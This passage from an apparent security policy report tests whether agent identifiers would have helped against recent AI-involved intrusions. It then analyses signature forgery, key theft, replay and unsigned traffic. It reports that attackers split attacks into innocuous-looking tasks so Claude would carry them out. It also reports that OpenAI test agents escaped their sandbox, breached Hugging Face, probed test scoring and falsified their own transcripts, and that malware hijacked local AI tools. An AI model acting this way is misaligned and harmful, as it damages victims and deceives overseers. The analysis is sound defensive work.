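Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that an identifier does not reveal malice. By itself, it cannot distinguish a compromised agent from a legitimate one or show whether an agent behaves as its metadata declares. An agent can also do serious damage within its permissions, and each step may look routine until someone pieces together the sequence. They expect identifiers to work best for agents that use APIs and worst for those that use an ordinary browser session. Identifiers work less well for a browser on someone's laptop than for a cloud browser, whose operator can sign its requests, as OpenAI already does.

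They cite no trial that measured how many more attacks defenders catch with identifiers, or how much sooner. Their general case for detection draws on Andrew Lohn's model of attackers who must get through several layers of defence. Each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to catch them, so even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce the attackers' chance of success. The model supports improving detection by any means, but it doesn't show that identifiers would improve it.

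Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose using AI to sort security alerts, and for that they can point to a controlled test in which analysts finished investigations 45–61% faster. A similar test of identifiers looks feasible. An insurer could plant simulated hijacked agents in its traffic, hide the identifiers from half of its analysts, and compare how quickly the two groups found the agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe critical infrastructure as a sensible place to find out whether identifiers help with detection.

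Until somebody runs such a trial, the best available test is to take known attacks and ask what an identifier would have changed.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and presented them to Claude as routine security testing. The framework also connected Claude to standard tools for scanning networks, testing passwords and searching databases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

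Anthropic does not describe what the targets' logs contained. Judging by the set-up, the targets would have seen scans and login attempts made with tools that human intruders also use, followed by sessions using stolen credentials. The pace might have suggested automation, but the traffic may not have contained anything that pointed to Claude.

In principle, an identifier could have helped a lot. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, but a common parent in the delegation records would have connected them. Thirty organisations could have found the same operator in their logs and called Anthropic. Instead, Anthropic discovered the campaign itself, because the activity went on for so long, and spent ten days working out its extent while closing accounts and notifying victims.

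In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic ran the model, but the attackers ran the tools that contacted the targets. Any identifier from Anthropic would have had to pass through the attackers' framework, where they could have removed it. A provider that runs the browser as well as the model can sign every request without customers being able to prevent it, but it loses this control when customers run their own tools. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect identifiers to help detect misuse of agents that providers host. The GTG-1002 case suggests that this holds only where the provider also sends the requests, which excludes much of what people do with programming agents.

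### The intrusions in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026 an unknown attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility serving the Monterrey area, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Dragos examined the attack on the utility. The company specialises in the security of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical processes.

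The attacker used two companies' models for different jobs. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude did the main technical work, planning the intrusion and writing and refining the tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Once the attacker was inside the utility's office network, Claude identified a server that linked that network to the industrial systems, recognised the server's importance without any prompting about operational technology, and prepared lists of likely passwords. The automated attempt to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

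The utility would have seen scans of its internal network, activity under compromised accounts, and a burst of failed logins on one sensitive server. It could not have seen the GPT models, because they worked only on data that had already left the network. Most of the more than 350 files that Dragos analysed were scripts that Claude had written, including a 17,000-line program with 49 modules. These scripts can run without any model, as ordinary software with no agent to identify.

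An identifier would have added very little here. The proposal covers outside agents that deal openly with a service, but this attacker was already inside the network and working through the utility's own machines. The burst of failed logins was enough to warn anyone monitoring that server, so Dragos recommends better monitoring of industrial networks and strong authentication.

An identifier might have helped only by linking the twelve victims. Researchers at Gambit Security linked them in late February, when they recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials. If the same identifier had appeared in all twelve victims' logs, it could have revealed the campaign while it was still going on, but the attacker controlled the tools and had no reason to leave one.

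### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The third intrusion had no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI later reported that agents escaped through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages. They found credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had exposed publicly, and between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

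Hugging Face detected an attack from its behaviour, and reconstructed much of it, without identifiers. The attack involved many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Hugging Face caught it when software that uses a language model to sort security alerts linked several alerts. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 logged events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible or whether a company hosted that model.

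Hugging Face could not tell whom to call. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure, in one case using key material left over from the earlier activity. The two companies linked the incidents only on 20 July. Credentials OpenAI had found among the agents' files turned out to be ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

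That server name worked as an accidental identifier. A deliberate one, naming OpenAI as the operator, could have led to a phone call several days earlier and perhaps to a shutdown before 19 July. Of the four cases, an identifier could have made the most difference in this one, by speeding up the response.

The agents probably would not have carried an identifier. OpenAI had not meant them to reach the internet, so it had no reason to equip them to deal with outside services. If OpenAI had signed all traffic at the edge of its network, the signature would have marked requests that went straight to Hugging Face, but not those the agents relayed through another company's application that they had hijacked. Telling the agents apart would have been harder still, because many of them shared a single credential for the package server until early July.

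Separate identifiers for each agent would have shown Hugging Face how many agents attacked it, but not what they wanted. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which sorts about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters and describes a single agent that wanted to steal test solutions. METR counted hundreds of agents and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked.

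METR also found that agents had worked out how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. An agent that does this might also drop or change its identifier. Falsified transcripts are a good reason for the receiving service to keep its own logs instead of relying on the operator's.

An earlier episode at OpenAI shows that attribution can achieve little on its own. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to a hacking evaluation, so they knew whose agents these were and what task they had. They still misjudged the danger, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

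### An open model on the attacker's own machines

The last case is more a type of attack than a single incident. An attacker downloads an open-weight model, runs it on private machines, and connects it to a freely available attack framework. No provider can monitor the model or close an account, and the attacker writes every part of every request.

Such attacks are probably happening already. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert on 30 November 2026, after responding to numerous incidents involving AI attack frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA gave no total and did not name the models, so some attackers may have used commercial ones, though Martin's account of the similar rise in Britain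 mentions cheap open models.

The target still sees scans, password attempts and stolen accounts, but there are more of them and they come faster. CISA found that the frameworks use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before. It advises organisations to look for unusual bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outbound traffic. Looking for these signs doesn't require knowing who sent a request.

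Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that agents on attacker-run models will mostly carry no identifier. Premise 3 does not apply to these attacks, because there is no identified traffic to learn from. Identifiers on everyone else's agents might still help by reducing unexplained traffic, but that benefit depends on premise 4. The benefit would also have to come quickly. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

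Identifiers are best suited to cases where an attacker hijacks a legitimate agent that already identifies itself to outside services, like the hospital's claims agent, but none of the four cases is of this kind. The closest real example that Mittelsteadt and colleagues give is the s1ngularity campaign of 2025, in which attackers used malicious prompts to make harmless agents help steal credentials. Those agents belonged to the victims and ran on the victims' own systems. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for hijacked agents and for routine traffic, but the attacks that prompted the proposal support it only weakly.

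| Case | What the target saw | What an identifier could have added | What it would not have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Probably scans, logins and stolen credentials | A link between some 30 targets and a provider to call | The attackers' ability to remove it |
| Mexican water utility | Internal scans and failed logins | A link between 12 victims, if the tools had carried it | The activity of scripts running without a model |
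| Hugging Face | Thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes | The operator's name, several days sooner | Requests relayed through a third party, and the agents' motive |
| Open model on the attacker's machines | Familiar techniques at higher speed | Nothing directly | The attack itself, which would carry no identifier or a false one |

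## Forged, stolen and misused identifiers

Comparing an agent with its past behaviour, or calling its operator about an attack, works only if the name in the log belongs to whoever sent the request. Both depend on premise 2, that an identifier will point to the right party and be hard to forge. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that attackers can spoof or get around identity systems, and they count a spoofed credential as itself a detection signal.

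Attackers usually have easier options than breaking a signature's cryptography. They can find a server that checks signatures carelessly, steal a key, register a new name, or feed instructions to an agent that already has valid credentials. Following the signing standard closely prevents careless checking, but no signing standard can stop someone from registering a new name or misleading a genuine agent.

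### An address the server never checked

Under Web Bot Auth, the agent's software writes the address in the `Signature-Agent` header. The header is as easy to fake as a User-Agent string until the server fetches the keys from that address and verifies the signature with one of them. Meunier and Major therefore forbid servers to attach any policy to an address before then.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose an analyst at the insurer LLMutual searches the logs for agents.tokenridge.example and counts every match as a visit from the hospital. The count then includes requests from anyone who wrote that address into a header, even with an invalid signature. LLMutual might block the hospital's real claims agent for scans that someone else ran, which can hurt both the hospital and the insurer. The insurer should log the claimed and verified addresses in separate fields, and its rules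 should use only the verified one.

The same problem can arise when a filtering company checks signatures for a bank and passes on the results. Meunier and Major allow this over a trusted channel between the two. But if the bank's server accepts such results from anyone who can reach it directly, a stranger can label their own requests "verified".

When a server can't verify a signature, it should fall back on the checks it uses for unsigned traffic, such as IP addresses and reverse DNS. It should treat the visitor no better than one that sent no signature.

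### A key credited to the wrong address

A server can also verify a signature correctly and still attribute an attacker's request to the hospital if it looks up keys by thumbprint alone instead of by address and key together. The log entry then looks like any other verified visit.

Meunier and Major add that several addresses may publish the same key, so recognising a key under one address reveals nothing about the others. Someone may also compile a list of many operators' keys, as people already do with IP addresses. A server may use such a list to check signatures, but it may attribute a request to an address only if the list includes an unexpired signature over the operator's directory, made with the same key. Otherwise the server knows only that the holder of that key sent the request. If two sources disagree, the server must use the newer one. It must therefore reject directory signatures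 dated in the future, which would otherwise override later corrections.

All of these are programming errors, so a buyer can test for them. A bank could set up two test addresses with different keys and confirm that its filter never attributes one address's requests to the other.

### Replaying a captured signature

Replay means copying a valid signature from one request and sending it again. Encryption hides signatures in transit, so an attacker usually needs access to one end of the connection or to something in between, such as a proxy or a log file that stores complete headers. Operators can also give signatures away. A long-lived signature that users paste into other companies' tools works like a password, and Meunier and Major warn against asking users to do this and against making one signature for many requests.

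How much a copier can do depends on which parts of the request the agent signed:

| Signed parts, besides the address of the keys | What a copier can send until the signature expires |
|---|---|
| Site | Any request to that site |
| Site and method | Any request of the same type, such as any page view |
| Site, method and path | The same type of request to the same page, with different query or form data |
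| Site, method, path, query and a hash of the body | The same request again |

If a signature covers the method and path, an attacker who copies it from a request for the status of claim 4471 can't use it to submit a new claim. Signing the full web address also protects the query string, but the signature then fails if a proxy reorders the query for caching. Signing query parameters individually avoids that problem.

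Even an exact repeat of a request can do damage. A second copy of a payment order may pay twice, and a server that wrongly treats a signature as permission to read a record will send the record to whoever repeats the request. To prevent this, the agent can include a nonce, a value that it uses only once, and the server can reject any nonce it has seen before. Meunier and Major leave nonces optional, but a server can require one before it accepts a request.

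To check nonces, the server has to look up and record each one in a single step across all the machines that accept requests. Otherwise, two copies of a request arriving at different machines at the same moment could both pass. The server also has to store each nonce until the signature expires. At 1,000 signed requests a second, that means storing 60,000 nonces if signatures last one minute, and 86.4 million if they last 24 hours.

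If signatures last only one minute and the hospital's clock runs 90 seconds slow, every signature it makes will have expired on arrival. An insurer might reasonably accept signatures that last a few minutes for page views and require nonces for payments.

Tokens can have the same weakness. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who captures an ordinary OAuth access token can use it. They describe a replacement, the proof token, which works only with a fresh signature over the method, the address, the time and a nonce. The proof token is part of an early IETF draft whose security section still read "TODO Security" in April 2026.

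### A stolen signing key

Someone who steals the key itself can sign any new request, with any nonce and expiry time, and it will pass every check. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for servers to refresh their copies.

The worst case here assumes the one-day caching time in the draft's sample directory and the 24-hour maximum signature lifetime that Meunier and Major recommend. In this example, Tokenridge General discovers the theft and removes the key at 9:00 on 1 December.

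- At 8:59 that morning, LLMutual's server had fetched the directory, with the stolen key still in it.
- Until 8:59 on 2 December, the server has no reason to fetch the directory again, and it accepts whatever the thief signs.
- At the next refresh, the server finds that the key has gone. Signatures made with it stop working immediately, even those with hours left to run, because the server no longer has a key to check them with.

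The thief therefore has almost 24 hours after the removal. This could become nearly 48 hours if LLMutual checks one signature and then issues a session credential for later requests, which the draft allows to save computing time. Meunier and Major advise that such a session should not outlast the signature, but a session that began just before the refresh, on a signature valid for 24 hours, would still run until the morning of 3 December.

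With a one-hour cache and a one-minute limit on signatures, the same worst case is 61 minutes. The hospital chooses the caching time, but the insurer has to enforce the limit on signatures, because a thief will ignore the hospital's practice of making each signature valid for one minute. Meunier and Major describe signature lifetimes as the only control that takes effect faster than removing the key. This is true for a captured signature, but the holder of a stolen key can make a new one.

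The hospital could also prolong the problem by taking its website offline after a break-in. Servers must not discard a cached key just because a fetch failed, since any outage would then cancel all of an operator's keys. A server that keeps using its cached copy during the outage won't learn that the stolen key has been withdrawn. The hospital should keep its directory online and publish a version without that key.

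It may be faster than any of this for the hospital to phone LLMutual, which could then block the old key by its thumbprint and go on accepting the new one. This is practical for a hospital with twenty insurers, but not for the operator of a consumer agent that visits millions of sites.

These calculations start when the operator discovers the theft. The key in the draft's sample directory is valid for 30 days, so a thief who took it on the first day could use it for a month if nobody noticed. A second, independent check would help. If the hospital's agent always connects from the same few addresses, a valid signature from any other address should prompt a call.

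### The theft of a Microsoft key

The theft of a Microsoft signing key shows how long discovery can take. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a group affiliated with the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used the key to sign login tokens. With these it read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

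Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It changed these keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped changing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. No alarm warned staff that an old key was still active.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, because Microsoft used separate keys for companies and governments. Customers had asked for one place to fetch both sets of keys, and Microsoft provided it without adequately updating the software that distinguished them. Its mail service therefore accepted government logins signed with a consumer key. Looking up an agent's key without its address is a similar mistake. In both cases, the signature was valid, but the server did not check whether that key was authorized to sign for that account.

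The State Department's security staff detected the intrusion before Microsoft did, when they noticed unusual access to the department's mail on 15 June. Their own alert, based on which applications normally opened mailboxes, used a detailed log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Few if any other victims had that log. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, 40 days after the first known access, though the access may have begun earlier, since the usual logs went back only 30 days. Microsoft also had to clear cached data from other systems so that existing credentials would stop working.

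Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer that could break the cryptography, but by March 2024 it still did not know how or when the group stole the key. It suspects a link to a break-in by the same group between April and August 2021, but has no specific evidence of one. If it is right, the group could have had the key for about two years.

The stolen key gave access to essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's service because one key signed for everyone. Web Bot Auth reduces this risk because each operator has its own key, so someone who steals one hospital's key can impersonate only that hospital. Shared keys, like the one Amazon was using for AgentCore in September 2026, bring the risk back. An identity provider that issued tokens to a thousand hospitals would also be a target much like Microsoft.

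The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping keys in isolated systems, replacing them automatically (monthly, for example), giving each customer a separate key, and logging every access to a key. Each technical safeguard on the board's list is already in use at one or more major cloud providers, so the safeguards are feasible, though a small agent company may struggle to implement them all.

Another safeguard on the list, keeping a record of issued credentials, suits agents less well. Google records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so it can recognise a forgery even when the signature is valid. The Board notes that this does not work for outside services that rely on a provider's logins. An insurer that receives requests from a hospital's agent is such a service, and its closest substitute is to ask the issuer about each token.

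After Microsoft invalidated the key, any further attempt to use it had to come from the intruders, which helped investigators trace them. An insurer could use the same method by keeping a list of the thumbprints of keys that operators have reported stolen. Without that list, a request signed with a removed key looks the same under Web Bot Auth as one signed with an unknown key.

### Discarding one identity and registering another

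Under Web Bot Auth, an operator with a bad record can start again at a new address, and an attacker can use many addresses at once. Anyone who controls a domain can create subdomains freely. If LLMutual allows each unfamiliar agent five login attempts, an attacker with 2,000 subdomains gets 10,000 attempts, all correctly signed. The draft blocks one way of multiplying identities by requiring servers to ignore anything after a question mark in the address of the keys. Otherwise, an operator could turn one set of keys into any number of identifiers by changing that part of the address.

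Counting by domain instead of full address would count those 2,000 agents as one. However, unrelated customers of a hosting company may share a domain, and a limit on one would then affect the rest. LLMutual could instead set a single shared allowance for all unfamiliar agents, but this would risk turning away a new clinic during an attack.

A list of banned agents is therefore weak protection, because a banned agent can return under a new name within minutes. The insurer would be much better protected if it reserved sensitive functions for a list of trusted agents that have a contract or several months of good behaviour. An attacker could register fifty addresses and behave well on all of them for half a year, but that takes planning, and the insurer could detect the scheme by noticing what the addresses have in common.

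### False descriptions under a valid signature

A signature protects a statement from alteration, but the statement can still be false. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of Agent Cards in A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents from different organisations find and contact each other. A card lists an agent's name, skills and login requirements, and its publisher can sign it. No outsider checks claims about the model or its behaviour, so a dishonest or careless operator can publish false ones.

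An agent can also put false information in a signed web request. Meunier and Major suggest that an agent might sign a header stating its purpose. An agent that is copying patient lists can state that it is checking a claim, and the signature will still be valid.

A false statement is still useful as evidence if it is signed. If the hospital and the insurer shared a secret, either of them could have produced the message, but with a key pair, only someone holding the hospital's private key could have signed it. The insurer can later hold an operator to a false statement if the operator has a contract or a reputation to lose, but this won't deter an attacker who has only a newly registered address.

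Receivers should rely on metadata only as far as they can test it. For example, LLMutual can confirm that Tokenridge General is a customer, but it usually can't confirm which model the agent runs.

### A genuine agent that follows an attacker's instructions

An attacker who can influence what an agent reads may not need the agent's key, as in the hypothetical case of Agent85CTQ. Security researchers call a program tricked into misusing its own authority a "confused deputy".

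Attackers tried to exploit AI tools in this way in the s1ngularity attack of 26 August 2025. They stole a publishing token from Nx, a set of software-building tools that developers install about six million times a week. For four hours they used it to publish malicious versions of Nx packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, the malicious packages searched users' machines for sensitive data, tried to use any AI tools installed there, and posted what they found on GitHub, a site for storing code.

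Had the victims' AI tools carried agent identifiers, the identifiers would have been genuine and would have named the victims.

The AI part of the attack worked rather badly. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the security company Wiz's analysis of data from more than a thousand victims, found that about half had at least one of the targeted AI tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default limits on which folders Gemini could open blocked almost a quarter of the attempts to use it. The AI tools extracted data in under a quarter of cases. They contributed fewer than 100 working secrets, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000, so conventional code did most of the damage. Models have become much more capable since August 2025, so these failures are weak evidence of what the same approach would achieve now.

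Nx recognised the malicious packages because they lacked a provenance signature, a record that npm attaches to show which build system produced a package. The stolen token allowed the attackers to publish packages but not to produce that record. Installers accepted the packages anyway because npm did not require the record. Defenders of agents can likewise ask for two proofs that a thief would have to steal separately. Nx has since replaced its stored token with a login tied to its build system, and a person must now approve each release.

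A revocation system would probably not solve the problem by itself, judging by what happened to the victims' tokens. GitHub users can cancel a leaked token, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than a day after GitHub had taken down the pages that exposed them. Attackers used leaked tokens to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public. The share of valid tokens fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk, which it could do because it had issued them. No one can do the same with Web Bot Auth keys, because each operator publishes its own.

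Cancelling credentials also comes too late for a hijacked agent that is already at work. Some companies keep credentials in a vault that makes requests on the agent's behalf, so a hijacked agent can't leak them, but it can still use the vault to make a harmful request. The remaining defences are to limit what the agent may do and to monitor what it does.

### Which claims a defender can rely on

Premise 2 claims both that identifiers are hard to forge and that they point to the right party. The first claim holds if the server checks identifiers properly and the operator keeps its key safe. The second is much less reliable, because the cryptography traces traffic only to an address and whoever holds its keys.

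| Claim about a request with a valid signature | Can a defender rely on it today? |
|---|---|
| A holder of this address's key signed these parts | Yes, unless someone has stolen the key |
| The sender is the same party as last month | Usually, though a thief or a new owner of the domain would inherit the record |
| The address belongs to Tokenridge General | Yes, once someone has confirmed it through a contract or a call |
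| The request is not a copy | Only if the server checks nonces; a short expiry just leaves the copier less time |
| The operator has no bad record under another name | No; requiring a long history makes a new name more expensive |
| The agent runs the declared model | No, without attestation |
| The operator intended this request | No |

The reliable claims are enough to keep records, find someone to call and learn how an agent normally behaves. With them in place, an attacker who wants to impersonate the hospital has to steal its key or hijack its agent, both of which are harder than typing a name into a header.

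A verified agent still needs monitoring. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it monitored activity in its mailboxes even when the logins were valid. If an insurer stopped monitoring agents with valid signatures, attackers would have a good reason to steal a signature.

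## Requests without an identifier and the risk of blocking too much

Most web requests carry no agent identifier, and nearly all of them are harmless. According to premise 4, a missing identifier is still informative. If so, identifiers on honest agents would help defenders find attackers who carry none. Otherwise, a service that distrusts unidentified visitors will mostly turn away its own users, which counts against the proposal under premise 5.

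Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that identifiers help partly by exposing warning signs, such as missing identifiers, broken credential chains, unverifiable origins and repeated attempts to re-register. Defenders would use these signs to decide which traffic to examine, log more closely or slow down. Meunier and Major take nearly the opposite position in their draft standard. They write that a server can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature, including whether the sender is a person or a program, or is hiding. They let each server decide how to treat unsigned requests, but say that the draft gives it no grounds for treating them differently.

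Each position is right for a different kind of service. A missing signature helps identify illegitimate traffic only where most legitimate visitors sign their requests, and most legitimate visitors to a website built for people never will.

### A public site and an interface for agents

This example uses two invented services. A hospital's public website receives 1,000,000 requests in a day. Legitimate agents send 10,000 of them and sign 4,000. Hostile agents send 100 and sign none. The other 989,900 come from people and older kinds of software and are also unsigned. An insurer runs an interface that only agents use. It receives 10,000 legitimate requests, of which 9,500 are signed, and 100 hostile requests, all unsigned.

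| | Public website | Interface for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests without a signature | 995,900 | 500 |
| Hostile requests without a signature | 100 | 100 |
| Hostile share of all requests | 0.01% | 1% |
| Hostile share of unsigned requests | 0.01% | 17% |
| Legitimate requests refused for each hostile one, if the service blocks everything unsigned | 9,959 | 5 |

On the website, setting aside the signed requests removes only 4,000 out of a million, which hardly helps the analyst find the hostile ones. On the interface, the same step leaves 600 requests, one in six of them hostile.

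The difference comes from the proportion of hostile requests that lack a signature divided by the proportion of legitimate requests that lack one. On the interface, this ratio is 100% / 5% = 20, so a missing signature multiplies the odds that a request is hostile by 20, from 1:100 to 1:5. On the website, the ratio is 100% / 99.6%, or about 1.004, so the odds barely change.

Wider adoption by agents would not change the result for the website. Even if legitimate agents signed all 10,000 of their requests, hostile agents would still account for only 100 of the 990,000 unsigned requests, because people send nearly all the rest.

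This largely reconciles the two positions. The working group that adopted the draft deals with websites that mainly serve people, and its charter excludes APIs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want infrastructure operators to demand identifiers from agents. Their argument works for an interface where the operator already knows that every visitor is an agent, but it fails for a patient portal because the hospital can't tell which unsigned requests come from agents.

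### How many agents have to sign

Even on an interface for agents, the signal is weak until nearly everyone signs. With the same 10,000 legitimate and 100 hostile requests, the figures change as follows:

| Legitimate requests that carry a signature | Hostile share of unsigned requests | Legitimate requests refused if the insurer blocks everything unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6% | 6,000 |
| 80% | 4.8% | 2,000 |
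| 95% | 17% | 500 |
| 99% | 50% | 100 |

Adoption by a plurality of agents, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues hope for, may be enough for useful activity records, but it is much too low to treat a missing identifier as a sign of hostility. At 40% adoption, an unsigned request is only slightly more likely to be hostile than any other.

The table also assumes that attackers never sign their requests, but they can sign from their own domains. If hostile agents signed half their requests, the hostile share of unsigned traffic would fall from 17% to 9%, and to zero if they signed all of them. An insurer should therefore check whether it recognises the address behind a signature, because a recognised address is harder for an attacker to get than a signature alone.

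A queue of 600 requests with 100 attacks in it would be a better use of an analyst's time than most security queues. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research in which false positives made up as many as 99% of alerts in some settings. But the same queue would be a poor basis for automatic refusal, because an analyst who opens a harmless request loses a few minutes, whereas a clinic whose claim the insurer refuses may not get paid.

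A broken identifier is much more informative than a missing one, even on a public website, because an ordinary browser never sends a bad agent signature. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 signed requests to the hospital's site (1%) fail because a proxy rewrote them or a clock ran slow. If attackers also forged the signatures on ten requests, one failure in five would be hostile. Defenders should therefore count broken and missing identifiers separately, although Mittelsteadt and colleagues list them together.

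### Who sends legitimate requests without a signature

People are by far the largest group sending requests without an identifier, because their browsers have no reason to sign requests as agents. Older software comes next. A billing program that a clinic installed ten years ago may file claims well, but someone would have to rewrite it before it could sign requests.

Small operators can in principle sign their agents' requests, but they have to publish a directory, protect a private key and replace it regularly. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) supports verifiable identity for agents but warns that the cost of compliance could be too high for hobbyists and open-source developers. It suggests simpler registration for them and exemptions for the smallest operators.

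Another group is researchers who archive pages, measure how sites behave or look for security flaws, often with scripts they wrote for one project. The canary-token study of AI scrapers and DataDome's test of popular websites both depended on seeing how systems treat an unknown visitor, so having to register first would have changed what they measured.

Blocking requests without an identifier could also shut out people who use assistive tools. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind user, works through the user's ordinary browser, so the server receives an unsigned request like any other visitor's. Newer tools may use an AI model to find a button or fill in a form for someone who cannot use a mouse. Hospital websites have more of these users than most sites do, and more reason to give them access.

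Agents that run in the user's own browser are the hardest to fit into a signing scheme. If a developer put the same signing key in every copy of a browser, any user could extract it and sign as the developer. Giving each user a separate key would avoid this but let sites track individual users, and Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to an individual.

The developer's servers could make the signatures instead. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes how the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on where to go next. Those servers could return a signature with each instruction. This would add some delay and would not work for an agent whose model runs entirely on the user's machine. But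 it suggests that some local agents send unsigned requests because their developers chose not to sign them.

### When a key directory is offline

A server may also be unable to verify a request that the agent signed correctly. If the operator's key directory is offline, only servers that already hold a copy of the operator's key can check the signature.

Meunier and Major warn that a directory outage affects every request that names the directory, at every server whose copy of it expires during the outage. An operator can cause such an outage itself if its website's bot-blocking rules also block the servers that fetch its keys. The draft therefore advises operators to exempt the directory from those rules.

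Suppose one large operator sends 3,000 of the 9,500 signed requests on the insurer's interface, and its directory goes down for a day, so the insurer can't verify those requests. If the insurer groups them with unsigned requests, the group grows from 600 to 3,600, and the hostile share falls from 17% to under 3%. Blocking the whole group would refuse 3,500 legitimate requests. Keeping unverifiable and unsigned requests separate avoids this, though an attacker could hide among the unverifiable ones by naming the operator whose directory is down.

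TinyFish, a technology vendor, warns in its newsletter that a site that starts handling such requests differently will spend months explaining a partner's outage.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In the best-known dispute over an agent that does not identify itself, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Comet Assistant, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon's central complaint, according to Srinivasan, is that Comet presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon also said that the Assistant created security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

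Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. On the legal question, it argued that its computers never accessed Amazon's. It said that Amazon sent pages to the customer's browser, and the Assistant worked on what the browser displayed, much as autofill enters an address. Amazon answered that the Assistant, unlike autofill, gets its instructions from a company's servers, in this case Perplexity's.

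In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's site. Perplexity appealed, with support from civil liberties and technology groups. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, also backed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a separate brief against Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, as the institute reports in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

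On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that this person was the customer. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person" under the law. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals. They limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, and said it did not settle whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

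Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

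No court has yet made a final decision on whether Amazon may keep the Assistant out. Eslinger reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) that at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. By 1 December the judge had removed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

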